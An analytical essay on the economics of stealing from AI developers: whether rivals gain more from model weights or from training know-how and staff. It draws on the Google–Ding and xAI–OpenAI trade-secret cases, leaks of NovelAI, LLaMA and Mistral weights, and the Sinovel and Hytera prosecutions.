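Data practices may account for much of the improvement in recipes. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen a million-fold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a drop that large. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better data, including text that other models had generated or cleaned, although he is not convinced that the data improvements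 were large enough.

Labs rarely publish the details of this work, and they spend heavily on it. In *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such environments. A rival that copied a few thousand of the best ones could train its own models on them until those models solved every task.

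The training text would be awkward to steal because there is so much of it. In the blog post *Model Maker Moats*, Edvin T. Berhane estimates that about 100 trillion tokens of raw text are available from the internet, of which developers keep about 10 trillion. At roughly four bytes per token, the filtered text would fill 40 terabytes, 20 times as much as the two-terabyte model discussed earlier. A competitor can collect the raw text on its own, but it lacks the filtering rules, the small models that score each page, and the proportions of code, mathematics and prose, all of which would fit on a laptop.

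A roadmap shows which research directions a leading laboratory expects to succeed. Suppose a rival has $400 million for exploratory research and splits it equally among eight directions. If it learns that the leader has tried all eight and is now funding only two, it can spend $200 million on each of those instead of $50 million. The rival would still have to work out how to make either one succeed, and the leader may have chosen badly.

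Plans also lose value once the product launches. Anyone who used OpenAI's o1 in 2024 could see that a model might do better by reasoning at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a comparable model within months. A rival that had seen OpenAI's plans a year before the launch could have started much earlier, but after the launch the plans would have added little to what it could learn by using o1.

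### What people add

Staff have tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment they have never written down and could not easily put into words. An engineer may recognise from the shape of an error curve that a training run is about to fail, or remember that the team chose a certain setting only because of a fault in its old chips. Someone who stole the settings without that explanation might copy the workaround without needing it.

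No two laboratories have the same hardware, software and data, so a documented recipe that worked in one may need changes to work in another. Someone who understands the reasons behind the recipe can make those changes. A rival might therefore benefit most from getting both the recipe and a person who helped write it, although hiring the person alone is much safer legally.

A rival may need to hire more than one person to acquire a laboratory's know-how. *Model Maker Moats* describes large laboratories as having separate teams for different kinds of performance, each with its own tests, and accepting a change only if it helps overall. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a 5 percent gain in mathematics is worth a 10 percent loss in planning travel. Berhane argues that no single employee can remember all the tests and the reasons for them, so a rival cannot acquire the process with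 one hire. This is one blogger's reasoning and not a study, but it suggests that a rival would gain more from hiring several members of a team than from hiring its most famous researcher.

Berhane, by contrast, considers algorithms easy to copy because one person can remember them. Trade secret law binds employees who change jobs, so he goes too far in claiming that sharing ideas has no legal consequences.

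### Ideas that others find anyway

A secret method gives a firm an advantage only until someone else discovers it or a better method replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the method's shelf life, and they think it lasts only weeks for some innovations and years for others. A training trick that leaves no visible sign in the product should keep its advantage longer than an idea that customers can see working.

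In the worked example, the method is worth about $19 million for each month it stays secret, or $115 million over six months. If the rival's engineers need two months to get it working, the gain drops to $77 million. If another laboratory publishes the method six weeks after the theft, before the engineers have finished, the thief gains nothing. Faster progress creates more methods to steal, but it also makes early publication more likely. If recipes improve 2.7-fold a year, as estimated in 2024, a 1.3-fold gain equals about three months of the field's ordinary progress. If they improve tenfold a year, it equals about six weeks.

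Open-weight models lag by four months in Epoch AI's figures, which is one sign that know-how spreads quickly. Brundage thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a commentary on Moonshot's 2026 model, argues that Moonshot came close to Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources by carrying out known methods well. It also argues that distillation contributed relatively little at most. If so, a capable firm hardly needs to steal recipes. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations against Moonshot are right, the case is weaker evidence that Moonshot worked independently, but it is still an example of a firm catching up without any known theft of a recipe.

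If rivals usually discovered a method themselves before they could have put a stolen one to use, *K* would be close to zero and the ranking would reverse. A firm that could use stolen weights privately would do better to take those, especially if the model was unreleased, and a firm that couldn't would have no reason to steal anything. However, a gap of a few months between whole models does not prove that every secret spreads that fast. A follower may reach the same capability by a different, more expensive route, and would still save money by learning the cheaper one.

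### Methods that do not travel

A stolen method may also fail in the rival's systems because it depends on a particular chip, the victim's data, or the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the effect of size by comparing a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture for processing text. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of large models in the paper's data, the transformer and later improvements together would reduce the compute needed more than 20,000-fold.

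That last figure extrapolates the results across five orders of magnitude, so it may be badly wrong. Even so, how much a thief gains would depend on the size of its training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that saves half the compute in small runs and 99.9 percent in very large ones. A small firm that stole it would see little of the benefit and might conclude that it had stolen the wrong thing.

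Most of the gains also came from two changes, both of them public. At 2023 levels of compute, the move to transformers accounted for 72 percent of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale), and the Chinchilla rule for most of the rest. The other changes tested added little. Most individual tricks may therefore not be worth the risk of stealing, though a rare one could be worth billions of dollars. A thief may not know in advance which tricks are valuable, so an entire archive of experiments, or a person who knows which results mattered, is a better target than any single document.

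Suppose the method in the worked example makes the rival's training only 1.05 times as efficient, instead of 1.3 times. The gain over six months falls to about $24 million, before subtracting the cost of changing the rival's software. If that cost is higher than the gain, using the recipe would lose the rival money, and the weights, which already include the victim's improvements, would be worth more. This risk is much smaller for a rival whose systems closely resemble the victim's.

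### Compute as the barrier

Some researchers think that better algorithms matter less than more compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that more compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models' predictions, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a firm whose compute was already the limit would gain nothing from stealing another recipe.

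In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A firm with a tenth of its competitor's compute would need about nine separate methods, each giving a 1.3-fold gain, to make up the difference (1.3⁹ is about 10.6). All nine would have to work together, and the competitor would have to lack all of them. If the firm stole the methods from that competitor, which presumably uses them too, it would close only the part of the gap that came from better methods and would still have a tenth of the compute.

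Brundage argues that companies should protect weights. Algorithmic secrets are valuable, in his view, because they help a company make better weights or use them more effectively, so what ultimately matters is who has the most capable weights. This argument works well if the thief cannot train a leading model. It is weaker if the thief is a large competitor, which can use the secrets to train new weights and sell them without the traces that would identify a copy of the victim's model.

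The importance of compute therefore strengthens premise 4 for some rivals and reverses it for others. A 23 percent saving is worth $2.3 billion to a firm that spends $10 billion a year on training, and $2.3 million to one that spends $10 million. The smaller firm could not train a frontier model even with the complete recipe, but it might be able to afford the roughly 15 chips needed to run a stolen one.

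## What has actually been taken in the known cases?

In the known cases where someone took an AI developer's secrets to a competing firm, or planned to, the material was code or documents. The best-known leaks of weights went to the public, and no case seems to have surfaced in which a competitor stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The accusations against competitors over models concern distillation instead. This pattern is consistent with competitors preferring know-how to weights, but nearly all the know-how cases began with a departing employee, so they are better evidence of what employees can take with them than of what their new employers want.

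| When | Owner | Who took it | For whom | What was taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo | Anthony Levandowski, an engineer | His own start-up, which Uber bought | About 14,000 files | Uber settled in 2018; Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count in 2020 |
| 2018 | WeRide, a self-driving car company | Former executives, allegedly | Their start-up, AllRide | Source code | Preliminary injunction in 2019 |
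| 2022 | NovelAI | Unidentified intruder | Anyone who downloaded it | Weights and code | Owner confirmed the breach |
| 2022–23 | Google | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Himself and his start-up, Zhisuan | Chip and data-centre documents | Theft proven; appeals pending |
| 2023 | Meta | Unidentified | Anyone who downloaded it | LLaMA weights | Owner demanded removal |
| 2024 | Mistral | Employee of an early customer | Anyone who downloaded it | Miqu weights | Owner confirmed the leak |
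| 2025 | xAI | Xuechen Li, an engineer | OpenAI, allegedly | Source code | Li denies wrongdoing; claim against OpenAI dismissed |
| 2025 | xAI | Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer, allegedly | OpenAI, allegedly | Source code and internal material | Claim against OpenAI dismissed |

### Google's chip and data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains its models. In the spring of 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Within a year he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 105 of these as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google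 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The secrets in the Ding case concerned the hardware and software used to train AI models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. All of this is know-how, but the list includes no weights or training recipe. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Ding, however, wanted them for a company of his own.

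While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputer. In a document he circulated in November 2023, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern swiped his badge at Google's offices. Google locked him out of its network late that year, about a year and a half after his first uploads, when it learned he had given a public presentation to investors.

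In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In June Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He found that by the end of 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On the judge's reading, the best-proven theft of AI secrets was for commercial gain.

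That reading is still in dispute. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan used the files. Prosecutors argued that the files let Ding skip large parts of designing a supercomputer, but his lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, accusing it of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. That wording does not specify whether its engineers built anything from the documents. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, according to The Straits Times'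 *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but Ding's lawyers describe the company as defunct.

The State Department also penalised MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and three affiliates for providing Zhisuan's seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and denied that the country's progress in AI owes anything to stolen secrets.

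Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $190,000 in restitution. Mint reports a further fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity had already ended his career and would deter others. The sentence is well below the ten-year maximum for each count, but it is poor evidence of what would happen to an established company caught with the same documents, since Ding's business barely existed.

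### xAI's code and OpenAI's recruitment

The xAI lawsuits fit the argument better because they involve two established developers. xAI is Elon Musk's company and makes the Grok models. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen secrets to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claims that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), xAI said that he had taken its "entire code base", and by September he was also facing a criminal investigation. Li has denied wrongdoing.

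A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI. xAI alleged that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that one of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to a personal device before leaving. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI replied that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before his first day. xAI had also emphasized a link that an OpenAI recruiter sent to Li the day before he uploaded xAI code to his own cloud account. OpenAI said the link led only to employment paperwork.

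xAI's amended complaint, as described by Tishler (2025), in *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, sets out what it considered secret. It lists Grok's source code and architecture, the training and fine-tuning processes, and the design of its data centres down to the cabling and cooling. It also claims product roadmaps, research plans and the prices xAI paid its suppliers. Tishler's summary does not mention Grok's weights. xAI does not treat all of its weights as secret: five days before suing Li, it had published those of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year.

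In its complaint, xAI also alleged a motive that fits premise 4. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, two areas Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4 because its own forthcoming update could not compete. OpenAI's lawyers answered that it did not need or want anyone's trade secrets, least of all those of a company "failing in the marketplace".

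Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, gave xAI a chance to amend it, and dismissed it for good on 15 June. In February she found that xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did. The amended suit focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave during recruitment. OpenAI had earlier said the presentation never took place. *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Lin held that asking candidates about their previous work is routine, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so.

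The ruling means that xAI failed to allege enough to continue. Nobody searched OpenAI's systems for the code, so the case cannot settle whether any of it arrived. OpenAI probably never had the chance to use any code from Li, because a court had barred him from working there until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that this early victory against Li weakened the suit against OpenAI, which could hardly have profited from his work if he never started.

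### Tracing a stolen file into a product

If the suit had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen material. In ordinary software cases, an owner can sometimes show this by examining the competitor's product. A court let the design software company Autodesk pursue its case against a competitor whose program had the same odd bugs, since independent programmers would be unlikely to make identical mistakes.

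WeRide won a preliminary injunction against AllRide by pointing to how quickly AllRide had progressed. AllRide demonstrated advanced self-driving ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, and WeRide's code would have been useful only with the radar there. Most competitors put it on the bumper or the mirror. The court later decided the case against AllRide as a punishment for destroying evidence, which suggests that the owner of a trade secret depends heavily on records that the other side controls.

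Neither approach works well for a language model. If a laboratory stole a method that keeps reinforcement learning stable over long runs, its next model might be better at difficult mathematics, but better data or more compute could produce the same improvement. A large gain within ten weeks wouldn't stand out either, because the industry's leading model typically changes every seven weeks. The model's behaviour would reveal the theft only if the method left an unusual trace.

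Know-how cases therefore tend to establish who took a file but end before anyone proves what it was worth to a competitor. Even the largest, the Waymo case, ended with Uber giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle while denying that Waymo's secrets had reached its technology. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing only one document, a weekly update on the self-driving project's goals and progress, which is close to a roadmap.

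### What firms pay for people

Hiring shows more clearly what competitors want, because the companies choose whom to pay. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its staff. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that month that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people could expect sums like that.

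These prices covered more than know-how. Microsoft and Google also received licences to the start-ups' technology, and Meta received almost half of a working business. A researcher's pay also reflects future ideas, which nobody could steal from the previous employer. Still, a competitor willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a small team evidently believes that much of what it lacks is in people's heads.

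The Scale deal also showed how seriously developers take the risk of leaks about their data practices. Scale had been preparing training data for Meta's competitors, and a supplier doing that work learns what its customers are trying to teach their models. Soon after the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too, although nobody had accused Scale of passing anything on.

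Companies also pay for finished models, which is some evidence against premise 1. In January 2026 Apple, which trains its own models, agreed to base its next ones on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Evidently, even a firm with plenty of engineers and money can want a better model than it has managed to build. Google might not offer the same deal to a direct competitor.

### Three leaks of weights

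The leaks of weights went differently. NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that generates stories and images. In October 2022, three days after the company launched its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the weights and source code soon appeared on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists were running the model on their own computers within days.

They also blended its weights into other models, and many of them believed that Anything V3, a popular free model for drawing anime, contained the stolen weights. Websites kept offering such blends openly. NovelAI announced the breach and kept selling its service, but it does not seem to have sued anyone over the copies. For small models and small firms, it was therefore possible to profit openly from stolen weights without being punished, at least once enough people had mixed them with other models.

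Meta guarded LLaMA less closely from the start. In February 2023 it offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. Programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the files, but in July it released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses.

AI companies' behavior in the months between is some of the best evidence for the argument. Anyone could download LLaMA, but a business that built a product on it would have broken Meta's terms. MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services, instead spent about $200,000 training MPT-7B, a model similar in quality to the smallest LLaMA, and advertised that customers could use it commercially. Another company, Together, led a project to rebuild LLaMA's training data from the description in Meta's paper. Both companies had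 customers or investors to answer to, and both chose to train a new model rather than use weights they could have had for free.

However, a replacement for the smallest LLaMA was cheap, so MosaicML's choice doesn't show what a company would do if the alternative to stolen weights were a $500 million training run. Meta had also published much of the recipe, so nobody had to steal that either.

The third leak was of a Mistral model, posted as miqu-1-70b in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. He added that the copy was watermarked, so Mistral had prepared for a leak. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal and suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Hobbyists also blended this model into others. The model was already old and Mistral was preparing better ones, and the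 leak did the company little harm.

In all three cases the owner found out within days, because whoever took the weights published them. A company that stole weights for its own use would keep them secret.

### What the record leaves out

In four of the known cases (Waymo, WeRide, Google and xAI), someone took, or allegedly took, know-how for a competing business. None of the known cases involved taking weights for a competing business. How much this supports the argument depends on how often each kind of theft becomes known.

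If rivals steal know-how *R* times as often as weights, and each know-how theft is *S* times as likely as a weight theft to become public, then the chance that a given public case involves know-how is *RS*/(*RS* + 1). The chance that four independent public cases all involve know-how is that fraction to the fourth power.

| | Both kinds surface equally often | Know-how theft surfaces ten times as readily |
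|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally common | 6% | 68% |
| Know-how theft ten times as common | 68% | 96% |

If thefts of know-how and weights are equally likely to be discovered, four know-how cases out of four are 11 times as likely when rivals steal mostly know-how as when they steal both equally. Someone who began with even odds between those two possibilities would then be about 92 percent confident that know-how theft is more common. If know-how theft is ten times as likely to be discovered, the same record is only 1.4 times as likely, and that confidence would be only 58 percent.

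Even these figures are too high for frontier AI. The first two cases are weak evidence about it, because a self-driving car company's most valuable secrets in 2015 were hardware designs and code. With only the Google and xAI cases, the ratios fall to 3.3 and 1.2.

Know-how theft probably does come to light more easily than weight theft, at least when it involves files. A departing employee leaves download records on a company laptop and then turns up at a competitor, which gives the old employer evidence and a reason to look. An outside hacker who copies a model gives the owner neither. In their interview with Sella Nevo, Rodriguez and Harris discuss the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders, thought to be Russian intelligence, hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They used it to enter more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft, and went undetected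 for about 14 months. The victims could establish which networks the intruders had entered, but often not exactly what they had copied. Nevo adds that private companies often try to play down the effect of a breach.

Owners also choose what to bring to court. An AI company that sued over stolen weights would have to tell its customers and investors that someone else had its main product. Suing a former employee over documents is less embarrassing and may discourage other staff from leaving. OpenAI accused xAI of suing to discourage departures. If OpenAI was right, some know-how cases reflect competition for staff as much as theft, and the record exaggerates how much know-how rivals have stolen.

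Access also explains part of the pattern. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, whereas few people at any developer can download the weights of its best model. Ding also took material related to his own job, which was useful for the business he wanted to start. An engineer changing jobs may benefit from old code and notes, but bringing a competitor's two-terabyte model would alarm most employers. These explanations would hold even if the new employer preferred the weights.

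The argument is about what a rival company would choose to steal, but in the Google and xAI cases the known or alleged thief was an employee acting before the new job began. This weakens the argument more than the small number of cases does. Ding was effectively his own employer, and Lin found no plausible claim that OpenAI had asked Li for anything. The cases therefore support the narrower conclusion that departing staff take know-how from AI companies. The evidence about companies' own preferences comes mainly from lawful behaviour, such as the sums they pay for researchers and MosaicML's decision to train a replacement for LLaMA.

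The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because they involve copied files and a person can take an insight without copying anything. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting people and weaknesses in staff management as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. The RAND team also warns that employees can unintentionally give away secrets in casual conversation or at conferences. If most know-how leaks involve no copied files, *S* could be well below one, and the true number of know-how thefts could be far higher than the court records suggest.

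## Which rivals could still profit from stolen weights?

A rival with stolen weights can avoid the risks of selling openly by running the model only for its own staff, since the owner then has no outputs to test. This casts doubt on premise 1, that a copy earns a rival little unless the rival deploys the model. The rival can also operate from a permissive jurisdiction, where an owner who recognises the copy still can't get an effective judgment. That casts doubt on premise 3, that penalties would cost the rival more than it gained.

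### What a rival could do with a private copy

The most valuable private use is probably research. The rival's engineers could have the model write and debug training code, suggest experiments, run them overnight and report the results. Anthropic already works this way with its own models. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, around 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026.

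If 16 chips can serve 100 agents at once, running 30,000 agents on a stolen model would occupy 4,800 chips and cost about $84 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A large laboratory could pay that, but it would have to take the chips from its own experiments or its customers.

Engineers can also get coding help from a competitor's model through an account, but to use it on secret work they have to send the competitor their unpublished code and plans. With a private copy, they could work on the same problems without revealing anything to the competitor.

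A rival could also use the stolen model to generate training data for its own next model. It would then keep the stolen model hidden and sell the new one, in which a white-box test would find no copied weights.

A copy of an unreleased model would also help a rival prepare for the owner's launch. If tests showed that the model fixed code much better than the rival's own but drafted contracts no better, the rival could cut its coding prices in advance and send its sales staff to law firms. The rival could also use the file's size to roughly estimate the running cost, and so the lowest price the owner could afford to charge.

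### Models that are not yet on sale

A rival gains most from using stolen weights privately when nobody outside the owner can query the model. In March 2026, a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents publicly accessible, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included draft announcements of Claude Mythos, a model described as larger and more intelligent than any Anthropic then sold. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers. According to the drafts, it planned a slow release because of the model's hacking ability and wanted to make it cheaper to run before general release. OpenAI had reportedly finished the main training of its own next model, code-named Spud.

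Both companies therefore had better models in-house than on the market. Competitors also learned from the leak that Mythos existed, which a thief would need to know before looking for it.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model, GPT-8, that makes its AI research five times as productive. A thief who ran GPT-8 internally would get the same multiplier and could overtake competitors that were ahead. He thinks the theft may be worth much less if the model does not speed up research. He also suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. A rival that expected only one would have a reason to wait for a model that speeds up research a great deal.

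A private copy also stays useful for longer than one for sale. The earlier estimate was that a stolen copy beats the rival's own model for min(*g*, 17) − *a* − *t* weeks, where *g* is how far the rival trails, *a* is how long after release it steals the model, and *t* is how long it takes to put the copy to use. Suppose the owner holds a finished model back for ten weeks, and the rival steals it on the first day (*a* = −10) and has it running two weeks later (*t* = 2). A rival that trails by six weeks then gets 14 weeks of use, whereas it would have gained nothing by stealing the same model on release day to sell it.

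That calculation assumes that the rival uses its own models only once they are on sale. If it starts using them as soon as training ends, and its next model will match the stolen one six weeks after the owner finished training, the stolen copy is useful for only four weeks.

### How much faster the research would go

Raj reports Anthropic's own measurements of how much of its AI research Claude does. The company rates each kind of task on a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. AL4 tasks made up 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

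These figures measure how Anthropic divides the work, and they don't show how much faster it goes. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.26, the factor is 1.35. If Claude also halved the time for another 64 percent of the work, the factor would be about 2.4. Both results are probably too high, since supervising an agent takes time and experiments take just as long to run when a model designs them. AI would have to do 80 percent of the work instantly to reach Banerjee's factor of five. But the share of work that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the value of a private copy could rise quickly.

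A rival gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own. If its research budget is *B* dollars a year, its own model multiplies research output by *m*, the stolen one would multiply it by *n*, and it can use the copy for *w* weeks, the copy is worth roughly

*U* = *B* × (*w*/52) × (*n*/*m* − 1).

The table assumes a budget of $5 billion and 14 weeks of use. Its last column also assumes that exposure would cost the rival $2 billion, as in the earlier example of selling a copy. All the numbers are invented.

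| Situation | Own multiplier | Stolen multiplier | Value of private use | Theft loses money if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal rival, modest speed-up | 1.3 | 1.4 | $104 million | 5% |
| Weaker rival, modest speed-up | 1.1 | 1.4 | $367 million | 18% |
| Near-equal rival, large speed-up | 4.5 | 5 | $150 million | 7% |
| Weaker rival, large speed-up | 3 | 5 | $897 million | 45% |

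A near-equal rival gains little in either case, and probably less than the table shows, because it would have fewer weeks to use the stolen model before its own caught up. A weaker rival gains several times as much. If AI multiplies research output several times over, even a fairly high risk of exposure may not deter the weaker rival, in which case premise 1 would be false for that firm.

### How an owner might discover private use

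Without a product to test, the owner would have to rely on traces of the break-in or on an informant. Fewer people and machines normally have access to an unreleased model than to one serving millions of customers, so unusual copying should be easier to notice and there should be fewer suspects. The rival's engineers who use the copy would have to know about the theft or avoid asking where the copy came from. If there were a 33 percent chance that at least one of 20 people would report the theft, as estimated earlier, that would be enough to deter every rival in the table except a weaker one that expected a large speed-up.

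The rival might also expose itself by selling a model trained on the stolen copy's answers. The research on fingerprints showed that such a model can pick up the original's habits of expression. If the owner noticed the resemblance, the rival could admit only to distilling the original, a far less serious charge than stealing its weights. That excuse would work only if the owner had already released the original or the rival had obtained answers from one of the owner's test customers. A careful thief would therefore wait for the release before selling anything trained on the copy.

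Private use of a stolen secret is no defence in law. In a 2024 opinion in Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, a US appeals court treated relying on a secret "to assist or accelerate research or development" as using it. Hytera went much further and sold products containing the stolen code, as did Sinovel, another Chinese manufacturer. Both cases show how well American courts can punish a foreign company.

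### Sinovel's wind turbines

American Superconductor, a US company now called AMSC, made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. One of its customers was Sinovel, which the law firm Orrick described in 2013 as China's third-biggest turbine maker. In early 2011 Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC.

Sinovel decided to steal the software instead, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Two of its managers persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel then installed software compiled from it in several turbines in Massachusetts. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over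 half its workforce.

Getting Sinovel to trial took years. Chief Judge Wood (2015) recounts in *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb* that prosecutors delivered a summons to the Texas office of Sinovel's American subsidiary in June 2013. Sinovel argued that this did not count as notifying the parent company in China, and it appealed when the trial judge disagreed. It conceded that it was not entitled to be treated as a foreign government but asked for "a thumb on the scale" because the Chinese state owned part of it. Hawkins (2015) reports that the appeals court found no rule to support that request and held that the company could not appeal at that stage.

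The trial finally began in January 2018 and lasted 11 days. The jury convicted Sinovel, and in July the judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the most the law allowed in the case. Congress authorized fines of up to three times a secret's value in 2016, after the theft. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss. It paid in renminbi to AMSC's Chinese subsidiary, according to Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018). The money therefore did not have to leave China, and AMSC did not have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment.

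At sentencing, the two Sinovel managers were living in China and Karabasevic in Serbia. A company in Sinovel's position might conclude that the theft had been cheap. The $57.5 million was about 7 percent of what Sinovel had agreed to spend with AMSC, although that larger sum also covered equipment, which the stolen code could not replace.

### Hytera's radios

Motorola paid engineers for years to develop its digital two-way radios. Hytera had worked on a competing product for three years without producing a working prototype. In 2007 Hytera's president, Chen Qingzhou, recruited a Motorola engineer in Malaysia and gave him shares later worth about $2.5 million. Two more engineers followed and downloaded over 10,000 technical documents, including source code. One of them stayed at Motorola while secretly on Hytera's payroll, and took more than 100 documents in response to specific requests.

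These requests make Hytera better evidence of what a company wants than the AI cases, in which employees seem to have acted for themselves. Hytera took both know-how and finished code. It copied parts of the code into its radios, including Motorola's minor programming errors in exactly the same places. Between 2010 and 2014 it launched radios that worked just like Motorola's, and it sold them worldwide.

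Motorola sued Hytera in 2017. In 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $543.7 million. The appeals court upheld $407.4 million for trade secret theft but told the trial court to reduce the $136.3 million for copyright infringement. Motorola could not recover Hytera's foreign profits under American copyright law because it had not shown that the engineers downloaded the code from a server in the United States rather than a copy abroad. An AI company that keeps copies of its weights in foreign data centres could have the same difficulty.

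American trade secret law reached further. Hytera had shown its radios at US trade shows, and the appeals court held that this was enough to make it liable for profits on sales worldwide. A foreign AI company that promoted a stolen model to American customers might face a similar claim for its worldwide profits.

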